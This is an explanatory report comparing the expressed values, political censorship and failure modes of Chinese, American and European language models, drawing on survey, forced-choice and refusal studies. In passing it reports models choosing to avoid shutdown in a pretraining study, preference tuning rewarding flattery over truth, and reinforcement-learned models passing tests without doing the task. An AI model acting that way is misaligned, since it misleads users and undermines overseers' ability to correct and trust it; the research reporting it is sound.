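# Do language models from China, the United States and Europe share values and failure modes?

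## What the question asks and how a model gets its values

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies turn these models into chatbots, coding tools and agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as answering email or running software. Most of the strongest models come from firms in the United States and China, and a smaller group comes from Europe. Developers in the three regions work under different laws, and the US and Chinese governments treat AI as a field of rivalry. Yet the developers read the same research, train on overlapping web text, and sometimes train on the outputs of one another's models. This report asks how much the models differ in their expressed values and their failure modes. Expressed values are the moral and political preferences that a model's answers show, whether or not it has inner convictions. Failure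 modes are the repeatable ways a model goes wrong, such as giving a false answer, helping with a harmful request or acting deceptively.

The question matters for two reasons. First, a model's values could influence the companies that use it. *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, from the think tank cep, warns that Chinese models could subtly favour Chinese perspectives inside European companies, and recommends the French developer Mistral instead. Second, a bank or ministry that keeps a second supplier from another bloc gains little protection if both suppliers' models fail at the same time for the same reason.

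### Who makes the models

The main US developers and their models are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

More companies build models in China. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. The e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen, and Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University and makes GLM. MiniMax is a fifth developer, and Gul names many more, including a food-delivery company.

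Europe has Mistral and a handful of public projects. OpenEuroLLM brings together 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres, led by Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, to build open multilingual models, according to Tech.eu's *Europe's answer to DeepSeek* (2025). The Swiss AI Initiative has released a model called Apertus. The European Open Source AI Index compares it favourably with Mistral's models, because Mistral publishes its weights (the learned parameters) but not its training data. Switzerland is in Europe but outside the EU, so Apertus does not count as European under EU law. With so few models available, "Europe" in a comparison of blocs can easily mean Mistral alone.

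American firms lead on ability. On 8 December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that Mistral Large 4 had scored 38 on the index in October, making it the best model from outside the United States and China, though it trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

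The American lead over China had been only 4 points in January. Some of the widening comes from changes to the test, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, both of which are hard for Chinese models. Estimates of the lag in months also vary. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, estimated that the leading open models were two to five months behind the best closed ones, according to ifeng's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

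Chinese models may well be used in more products than the more capable American ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter, while the American frontier models are closed, according to the Brussels think tank CFG. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates Chinese open models' overtaking of American ones to the summer of 2025. By August 2026 Alibaba was claiming more than 3 billion downloads of its models in six months. Hugging Face's count for the year was 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, Fortune (2026) reported.

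### From web text to finished product

Developers in all three blocs build a model in roughly the same order, and a value or a flaw can enter at every step.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer takes a network with random parameters and trains it on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that came next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard account, in which this produces a base model that is fluent but not yet suited to particular uses.

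A base model can have leanings, and they depend partly on what its training text says about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards), and varied only the text about AI. They then asked the models to choose between an action developers would want from an AI assistant and one they would not, such as avoiding shutdown. On questions drawn from articles, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the unwanted action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered that to 31%. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the corpus, lowered it to 9%.

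The team had written those documents to match the test questions, which could have explained the 9%, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on a second set of questions for which they had written no documents. Much of the effect survived later training. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for good conduct, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, against 9% for the model with the added documents. Documents about badly behaved AI had much less effect. They raised the rate to 51% on the matching questions and not at all on the others, and after fine-tuning that model did better than the ordinary one. These results only partly support the popular idea that gloomy stories about AI produce bad AI. Still, a model can pick up a leaning before anyone at the company has written any rules of conduct, and two companies that collect the same web text may end up with models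 that share the same leaning.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this mostly draws out and formats abilities that the base model already has. Supervised fine-tuning also sets the model's opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed base models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families through the process. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the answers as support, neutral or oppose.

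One of the training sets Bhatia and colleagues used, WildChat, consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tends to give neutral, refusal-style replies. Fine-tuning on WildChat quickly made the models more neutral about immigration. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak within the first tenth of training. Another set, Alpaca, made the models more supportive of immigration. The American and Chinese models shifted in the same direction on the same data, although the makers of both sets wanted to teach instruction-following, not a view on immigration. They did not test a European model.

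Preference tuning often follows. A judge, either a person or a small model that predicts human taste, scores competing answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones with higher scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a model judge can give high scores to flattering or misleading answers, so this step shapes taste well but correctness poorly. The model being trained could easily learn here to please readers at the expense of the truth. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that preference tuning rarely changes the opinions set by fine-tuning, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets differ more in style than in stance. "Rarely" seems a little strong, since one of their three algorithms raised support on immigration by 0.18, more than the 0.15 that Alpaca fine-tuning had produced in the small Llama model. The effect of one algorithm also grew much larger when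 they built pairs of answers that openly disagreed about values.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The reward can come from a judge or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers who want a model for reasoning or agent work often skip preference tuning and go straight to this stage. The danger is that a model can earn the same reward by making the tests pass without doing the job.

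Finally, the company builds the model into a product. It writes standing instructions that the user never sees, and it may run separate programs that block certain requests or answers. China's rules for generative AI, which limit what a public chatbot may say, can affect these instructions and filters as well as the earlier training. The instructions and filters are not part of the model's weights. CAISI warns that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. A researcher who downloads the weights may test the model without the filters that users of the app encounter, and this difference alone can make two studies of "the same model" disagree.

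### What "origin" can mean

In this report, a model's origin is the country of the company that developed and released it, regardless of where its data and base weights came from or where it is hosted. This definition is convenient, but it leaves out a lot.

Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, markets its AI assistant, Lumo, as European. Proton's *Lumo privacy* lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and the Swiss Apertus 1.5 among the models behind it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5 partly on answers taken from Claude without permission. (Training one model on another's outputs is known as distillation.) Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and it can observe requests to Claude more directly than Alibaba's training. Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, told a Swiss news agency that the company had chosen Germany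 for the servers, according to Heise's *Surveillance*. A user in Madrid who asks this Swiss service a question may therefore get an answer from a Chinese model that was trained partly on an American model's outputs and runs on a server in Germany.

Which of these countries matters depends on the concern. Hosting a model on German servers affects which authorities can demand data from the operator, but it doesn't change the model's answers. The pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and filters are what matter for expressed values. EU Alternative's *The State of European AI* (2026) criticizes the press for using "European AI" to mean models made in the EU, hosting on European infrastructure, and assistants that keep users' prompts off foreign servers. Lumo fits the last two descriptions, but it doesn't fit the first when it answers with Qwen.

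One of Lumo's original models was built on a Chinese model, though few users could have known. Notebookcheck listed it as "Nvidia's OpenHands 32B", but it came from the American start-up All Hands AI. Wang explains in *Introducing OpenHands LM 32B* that the team made it by further training Alibaba's Qwen Coder 2.5. It is therefore a derivative model, meaning one made by further training someone else's open weights, and under the rule above it counts as American. At launch Proton assured users that Lumo was "not a partnership with OpenAI or other American or Chinese AI companies". That statement was compatible with using Qwen, since downloading open weights doesn't require a partnership.

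A hosted service can distort comparisons by returning another model's replies. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's replies as Kimi's almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. A researcher who compared Claude with "Kimi" through that service could have tested Claude twice and mistaken the result for agreement between Chinese and American models.

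### Similar answers, similar rates, same cases

People who call Chinese and American models alike may mean that the models give similar answers, fail at similar rates, or fail on the same cases. These claims are easy to confuse, but only the last would make a second supplier's model useless as a backup.

Suppose a bank has model A sort 100 emails into honest and fraudulent, and A gets 10 wrong. The bank then buys model B for a second opinion. Here is what it might get:

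| Emails that B gets wrong | Both wrong | Same verdict from both | A's errors that B gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10 as A | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 10, with no relation to A's | 1 on average | 82 on average | 9 on average |
| 10 others | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 20, including all of A's | 10 | 90 | 0 |

In the first three rows, A and B have the same error rate, but B catches anywhere from none to all of A's errors. Overall agreement is also a poor guide to how useful B is as a backup. Even when their errors never coincide, the models return the same verdict on 80 emails because both are mostly right. In the bottom row, B errs twice as often as A and catches none of A's errors.

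Failures are independent when the chance that both models fail equals the product of their separate chances. In the example that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one email in a hundred. Failures are correlated when both models fail together more often than this. A study has to look at individual cases to detect correlation, because the two error rates, even from a large study, don't show how often the models fail on the same case.

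However, two models can share errors simply because some cases are hard, even if their training has nothing in common. Suppose 20 of the emails are hard enough that each model independently gets half of them wrong, while neither makes a mistake on the other 80. Each model still gets 10 wrong, but they now share five errors on average instead of one. The bank may not care why its backup is weak, but anyone who attributes the overlap to shared web text or distillation must show more of it than hard cases alone would produce.

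Averages can also mislead about values, where often no answer counts as wrong. Two models that each side with the individual against the group in 60 of 100 dilemmas have the same score but could disagree on as many as 80 of the dilemmas.

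## Moral values in questionnaires and forced choices

Researchers mostly measure a model's moral values by giving it a questionnaire written for people, or by making it choose between pairs of outcomes until they can rank all the outcomes. The questionnaires have produced the clearest comparison of Chinese and American models so far. Both groups of models answer them more like Americans than like Chinese people.

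### Ten Chinese and ten American models

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) compared ten American and ten Chinese models. The American models were versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The Chinese models included DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and Baidu's Ernie. The newest, such as Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, came out in mid-2025. The study included no European models.

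Each model took two surveys. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 has 36 statements, six for each of six concerns (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). Proportionality means reward according to merit. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. The second survey consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world since 1981. Respondents rate how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The team compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people on the first survey, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people on the second. They asked the models the questions in English and in Chinese, and either told each model it was Chinese, told it it was American, or didn't mention nationality. They ran every combination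 20 times and averaged the ratings.

Raw ratings mix up what someone cares about with how freely they hand out high numbers. The team therefore z-scored them: from each rating they subtracted that respondent's own average, then divided by the respondent's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. Next they computed cosine similarity, which treats each list of scores as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Suppose a model and two people rate three statements:

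| | Care | Loyalty | Purity | z-scores | Similarity to model, raw ratings | Similarity to model, z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1, 0, −1 | – | – |
| Anna | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0, 1, −1 | 0.98 | 0.5 |

Anna has the same priorities as the model but gives lower numbers, while Ben puts loyalty first. Ben's 0.5 is the sum of the item-by-item products of the z-scores (1×0 + 0×1 + −1×−1 = 1) divided by the product of the two arrows' lengths (√2 × √2 = 2). On raw ratings, Anna and Ben look equally close to the model, and only z-scoring separates them. But z-scoring removes the overall level of the ratings, so a model that found everything more justifiable than people do would not stand out.

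On the moral foundations survey, all twenty models were closer to the American respondents than to the Chinese ones, by about 0.175 on average, and a model's origin made no detectable difference to that gap. On the World Values Survey the gap was 0.30, which is large relative to the average similarity of about 0.43 between a model and a person. Origin mattered a little on this survey, where the coefficients imply a gap of about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones, a difference of only a tenth of the overall gap. The team compared Chinese respondents with the answers that models gave in Chinese, which favored a closer match with those respondents.

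In the moral foundations results, the Chinese respondents' average ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so part of the gap might reflect how varied the Chinese answers were. But Haslett and colleagues found that every model leaned toward the Americans much more strongly than the Chinese average did. The World Values Survey is the cleaner test because the Chinese average there was closer to Chinese individuals.

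To find out which items caused the gap, the team removed them in turn and recalculated. Without the care items, the gap on the moral foundations survey shrank by 0.056, about a third. The models and the Americans rated care above every other concern, while the Chinese respondents gave it average ratings. On the World Values Survey, no single question accounted for more than about a tenth of the gap. The largest contributions came from the questions on homosexuality (0.028), corporal punishment (0.025), casual sex (0.019) and claiming government benefits without entitlement (0.018). The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of the other two. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

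Chinese prompts and Chinese personas changed fairly little. On the World Values Survey, similarity rose by 0.042 when the prompt was in the respondent's language, by 0.038 when the persona had the respondent's nationality, and by 0.008 when the model came from the respondent's country. On the moral foundations survey, the figures were 0.017, 0.014 and 0.004. Haslett and colleagues call the mitigation slight, which somewhat understates it for the World Values Survey. Switching to Chinese moves a model towards the Chinese respondents and away from the Americans, so the gap narrows by twice the figure, and language and persona together would narrow it by about 0.16. Even so, the models stayed closer to the Americans. On these figures, changing the language moves the answers about five times as far as replacing an American model with a Chinese one.

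### American values, or those of rich democracies?

Haslett and colleagues had respondents from only two countries, so they could not tell American values from Dutch or Japanese ones. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models, including DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and one from Alibaba, on 63 survey items in 11 languages between November 2024 and April 2025. Whatever their origin, the models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on issues such as social tolerance. Among the countries in the study, their answers leaned towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, so "American" is probably too narrow a label for the values that Chinese and American models share.

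A newer test by The Economist, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), placed 25 models on two scales that social scientists derive from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular, and the other from valuing security to valuing personal freedom. Most models scored as more secular and higher on personal freedom than even the Western democracies. The exception was Grok, an American model, which scored high on freedom but was more traditional than nearly all countries.

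However, two models that both lean towards Americans can still disagree with each other. *Divergence or Fusion?*, a 2026 AAAI conference poster by Ma, Tong and colleagues, compared models directly by having 11 Chinese and 9 American models rank 25 values under five headings: practical, epistemic (such as accuracy), protective (such as preventing harm), social and personal. The two countries' models did not differ significantly under any heading, and their five highest and five lowest values largely overlapped. Grouping the models by similarity produced four clusters, each containing models from both countries.

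Ma and colleagues conclude that the values of models are "engineered, not cultural", which is a stronger claim than their data support. With so few models, a real difference of moderate size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The team also chose values that suit an AI system, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and a company in either country is unlikely to sell an assistant that ranks accuracy low. The poster shows that Chinese and American firms want similar things from an assistant, but it provides less evidence about topics on which the two populations disagree, such as casual sex or loyalty to one's country.

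### Evidence for a split by origin

An earlier comparison suggested the opposite. Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that two American models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, expressed individualist values, while the Chinese models ChatGLM-2 and Ernie expressed collectivist ones. Haslett and colleagues object to the human comparison group, 30 Chinese university students whom Liu and colleagues treated as a stand-in for Westerners on the assumption that young, educated people are more individualist. Thirty students can't represent China, let alone the West. The study also covered only four models, all now several generations old.

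*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) has better evidence of a difference, though for only one Chinese company. In it, DeepSeek, Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok rated how acceptable people's behaviour was in a series of dilemmas. In Mandarin, DeepSeek was stricter than the American models about dilemmas involving institutions (an average rating of 2.36 against 2.84) and more lenient about those between individuals (2.12 against 1.79). In English, the gap on institutional dilemmas was smaller (2.71 against 2.94).

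A model that had learned a stricter morality overall should have been stricter about both kinds of dilemma. The study's explanation is that DeepSeek's training in Mandarin included content moderation aimed at particular scenarios. In a second experiment with other model versions and stories, the result on institutions was nearly as large, but the leniency in dilemmas between individuals mostly disappeared, so only the result on institutions looks dependable. DeepSeek was also the only Chinese model tested, so the study can't show whether the result applies to Chinese models in general or only to DeepSeek.

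The language of the questions deserves at least as much attention as the origin of the model. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey items to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. Haslett and colleagues found a modest effect of Chinese prompts, but they measured whether answers moved towards those of Chinese people, while Han and Liu measured any change in the answers. A model's answers can change a great deal in Chinese without getting much closer to those of Chinese people. Model origin had a small role in both results.

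Country of origin also explains little when models from the same developer differ in their values. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), The Economist's test found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were "near-twins", while DeepSeek's 2025 model R1 and its 2026 model V4 Flash were far apart.

### Forced choices and exchange rates

A cautious model can answer most questionnaires with ratings from the middle of the scale. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made models choose between two options instead. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking Earth. They showed a model two at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, which gave a probability that the model would prefer one event to the other.

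From these choices they estimated a utility for each event, meaning a number that stands for how much the model favours it. Their formula treats the utility of event x as a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx², and likewise for y:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns a distance into a probability. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. If none fit well, the model has no consistent ranking. The fit was better for more capable models, and the largest ones had circular preferences (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) less than 1% of the time.

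Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates by asking models to choose between saving N lives in one country and M in another, then fitting a curve U(N) = a × ln(N) + b for each country. Suppose the curve for country X is ln(N) and the curve for country Y is ln(N) + 2.3. Ten lives in X then have a utility of 2.3, the same as one life in Y, so the implied exchange rate is ten to one. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that Chinese lives ranked between American and Pakistani ones. The team notes that the same model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

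These ratios should not be taken too literally, because the logarithm makes them very sensitive to the slope a. If both curves in the example had a slope of 0.5 instead of 1, the same difference of 2.3 would give an exchange rate of about a hundred to one. A model whose choices depend only weakly on the numbers can therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it only mildly prefers one country to another.

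Mazeika and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the utilities of every pair of models. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had more similar utilities, across different model families. The team call this utility convergence, and it is their most directly relevant result for comparing the three blocs. They suspect that overlapping training text is the cause.

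The convergence may partly reflect noise. Weak models answer erratically, and erratic answers don't correlate with those of other models. As models improve, their utilities would therefore become more similar even if their underlying preferences didn't change. Some choices are also so easy that any model that understands the sentences will agree, such as preferring a kayak to an asteroid strike. The method can still detect disagreement. When a model imitated American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. For comparing blocs, the choice of models is a bigger limitation, because the only Chinese family tested was Alibaba's Qwen, in versions up to Qwen 2.5 from 2024, and no European models were included.

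Newer models differ more visibly when the choices concern named people, companies and countries. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) reports "clear differences" in whom the models favour and trust. The public dashboard displays GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model chooses which of two countries' growing influence it would welcome more, and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. It answers similar questions about companies and people. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the dashboard, converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 400-point lead means that the model should pick the higher-rated name about ten times for every time it picks the other.

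The dashboard is compatible with the 2025 convergence result, because models can agree that falling poverty is better than a government shutdown and still disagree about which chief executive to trust. But three of the four models shown are American and one is Chinese, so a difference between DeepSeek and the rest could just as well come from the company as from the country. The ratings are also noisier than those of Mazeika and colleagues, because the center ran each pair only once in each order.

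### Mistral and other European models

There is little evidence on European models. Haslett and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, *Utility Engineering* and the dashboard all leave them out. Most of the evidence that exists is about Mistral, and it doesn't show a distinctively European set of values.

The best recent source is Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, in English and 20 times each, and compared the models' most frequent answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. A score of 1 would mean that a model always gave the same answer as the person. On the questions that every model answered, the scores were:

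| Model | Developer's bloc | Agreement with respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 0.745 |
| Mistral Large | Europe | 0.708 |
| DeepSeek V4 | China | 0.608 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (high effort) | Europe | 0.584 |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 0.581 |

The model closest to Europeans and one of the most distant were both American. The two Mistral models were further from each other than DeepSeek V4 was from GPT-5.5. On this measure, a company seeking European values would do better with Claude than with Mistral, and if it chose Mistral, the specific model would matter. A weakness of the measure is that it gives partial credit for near misses, so a model can score fairly well with almost everyone by staying near the middle of the scale. The models best matched respondents who were richer, more educated and from more western parts of Europe.

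*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested a different European model, the Polish Bielik-11B-v3, along with Google's Gemma3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Each model answered World Values Survey questions as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education, and the paper measured how far the spread of its answers was from that of real people of each kind. No model did best on its own country. Of all the combinations of model and country, Qwen on Chinese respondents had the worst fit, with a distance of 0.436, where 0 is a perfect match. Qwen was also the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters against 11 and 12 billion, which may explain part of the poor fit.

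In one comparison, Mistral did differ from both an American and a Chinese model. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) examines whether models' moral judgements shift with the circumstances of a dilemma as people's do. In its 36 English-language tests for the United States, GPT-4o flattened the shift in 20, DeepSeek R1 in 12 and Mistral Large in 3. But Mistral Large fully matched the human pattern in at most 8, because it often exaggerated or reversed the shift.

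### Refusals, wording and conduct

GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5 refused some World Values Survey items in all 20 runs, including the question on abortion, so Haslett and colleagues had to leave these five models out of their main analysis of that survey. When the models were given a persona, only three had to be left out. The team repeated the analysis of individual questions with this larger group and found the same pattern, which makes it unlikely that refusals created the American tilt.

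Refusals may still hide differences between developers. In the test by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer about 21% of the time, GPT-5.5 about 5% and DeepSeek V4 about 1%. The two Mistral models again differed widely, at under 1% for Large and about 10% for Medium 3.5. To compare all the models on equal terms, the team had to drop eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or particular institutions, where one would most expect Chinese, American and European models to differ. The dashboard also discards refusals, so the ranking for a model that often refuses is based on fewer comparisons.

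Answers also vary between runs and between wordings. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 77% of questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%, so a value it expresses once may not appear in the next run. In forced choices, some models keep picking the same letter when they have no clear preference. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has no other way to. Consistent with this, averaging over both orders of the options made the fitted utilities predict the model's choices better. They also found that the utilities barely changed with translation, typing errors or rephrasing, but reported those checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

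The language a model reasons in can change its verdict on a moral dilemma. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave models dilemmas in English and Chinese and separately controlled the language of their reasoning. The reasoning language accounted for about twice as much variation as the language of the dilemma. A study that translates only the questions could therefore miss most of the effect of language.

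Questionnaires designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model. People's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, someone who accepts divorce is more likely to accept casual sex, and psychologists use such correlations to argue that a survey captures a real trait. According to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), earlier studies of models treated the answers as independent. A model could match the American average on every question yet give a combination of answers that no American would. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that these correlations are weak in models. Models may also have memorised the World Values Survey and its published results, which is why Wightman and colleagues used a different survey.

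The similarity between Chinese and American models still seems real, because random noise would not push twenty models towards the same group of respondents, and the similarity appears in several surveys and in forced choices. But the models may be more alike in how they answer surveys than in how they act. *Tracing Moral Foundations* also cites work on "moral hypocrisy", in which a model endorses a principle and then contradicts it when judging a concrete case. Mazeika and colleagues came a little closer to testing conduct by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, which is well above chance, but these answers are still statements rather than actions. Pourdavood, in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 World Values Survey items to Claude Sonnet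 both as survey questions and as requests for advice, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. Running the same paired test on Chinese and European models would show whether models that answer surveys alike also give people the same advice.

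## Political answers and the effect of state rules

Chinese and American models give similar answers about divorce and euthanasia, topics on which neither government tells developers what a chatbot should say. But China regulates what public chatbots may say about the state, and Chinese models often refuse questions about Chinese politics that American models answer. It is hard to tell how much of this difference the rules cause, because decades of censorship have also shaped the Chinese web, and American developers train on some of that text too.

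### What China's rules require

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how they work. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Before launch, their providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC counted 238 completed filings in 2024. Providers must also use lawful training data, screen for illegal content, and retrain models to prevent it.

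A Chinese national standard in force since 1 November 2025 makes "core socialist values", a phrase too vague to train a model on, more concrete. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, each developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, cover every language its service supports, and update the bank at least once a month. The standard lists 31 risks, with violations of core socialist values at the top. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, tests whether a model treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

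A company can comply by removing documents before pretraining, by fine-tuning the model to refuse or to give the official line, or by filtering the finished product. The CAC then checks the results. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank quoted by Pan and Xu, specialised CAC teams audit how models respond to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security firm 360 had improved its blocking of sensitive content. The CAC can fine companies or shut them down, and Article 21 refers violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

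Neither the EU nor the United States has a comparable rule. The EU's AI Act sorts applications by risk and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*). Its Article 53 also requires models to be documented, according to *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026). Neither requirement prescribes an opinion of any party or leader, though national bans on some speech, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, still apply. The First Amendment leaves the US government little room to dictate a chatbot's politics. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models, but it doesn't cover what companies offer the public.

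### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The American models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2 from 2023, and GPT-4o, tested in 2025. Each question asked the model to introduce a person, event, law or organisation, such as Tank Man, Xi Jinping or the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They took the topics from events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, though they could not get that many from Ernie Bot at every setting.

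When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu identified refusals using a length limit of 100 characters and phrases such as "sorry" or "I do not know", so an honest admission of ignorance could count as a refusal. This may be why an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 had the highest refusal rate among the American models.

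The Chinese and American models differed less clearly in accuracy. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, compared with 6–10% for the GPT models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were both at about 8%. BaiChuan refused so often that it may have had fewer chances to be wrong. Some inaccurate answers read like official statements. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Other inaccurate answers could come from a lack of knowledge. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu treat such fabrications as a sign of censorship, but they acknowledge that a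 model trained on little text about a subject may also make things up.

Pan and Xu treat short answers as a third sign of censorship, but the evidence for this is weak. Their supplement shows that, excluding refusals, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 405 characters and ChatGLM's 447, compared with 386 for GPT-4. The American average is higher mainly because GPT-4o writes long answers.

All these figures come from developers' interfaces, and people who use the apps may encounter more censorship. In manual tests, Ernie Bot sometimes responded to a sensitive question by telling the user to change the subject, then erased the conversation. The blocking can also be crude. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

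### Training data or regulation?

Factors other than regulation could also explain the refusals. Chinese developers might have weaker technology or customers with different preferences, or they might have trained their models on web text that censors had already filtered. Pan and Xu use two comparisons to test these explanations.

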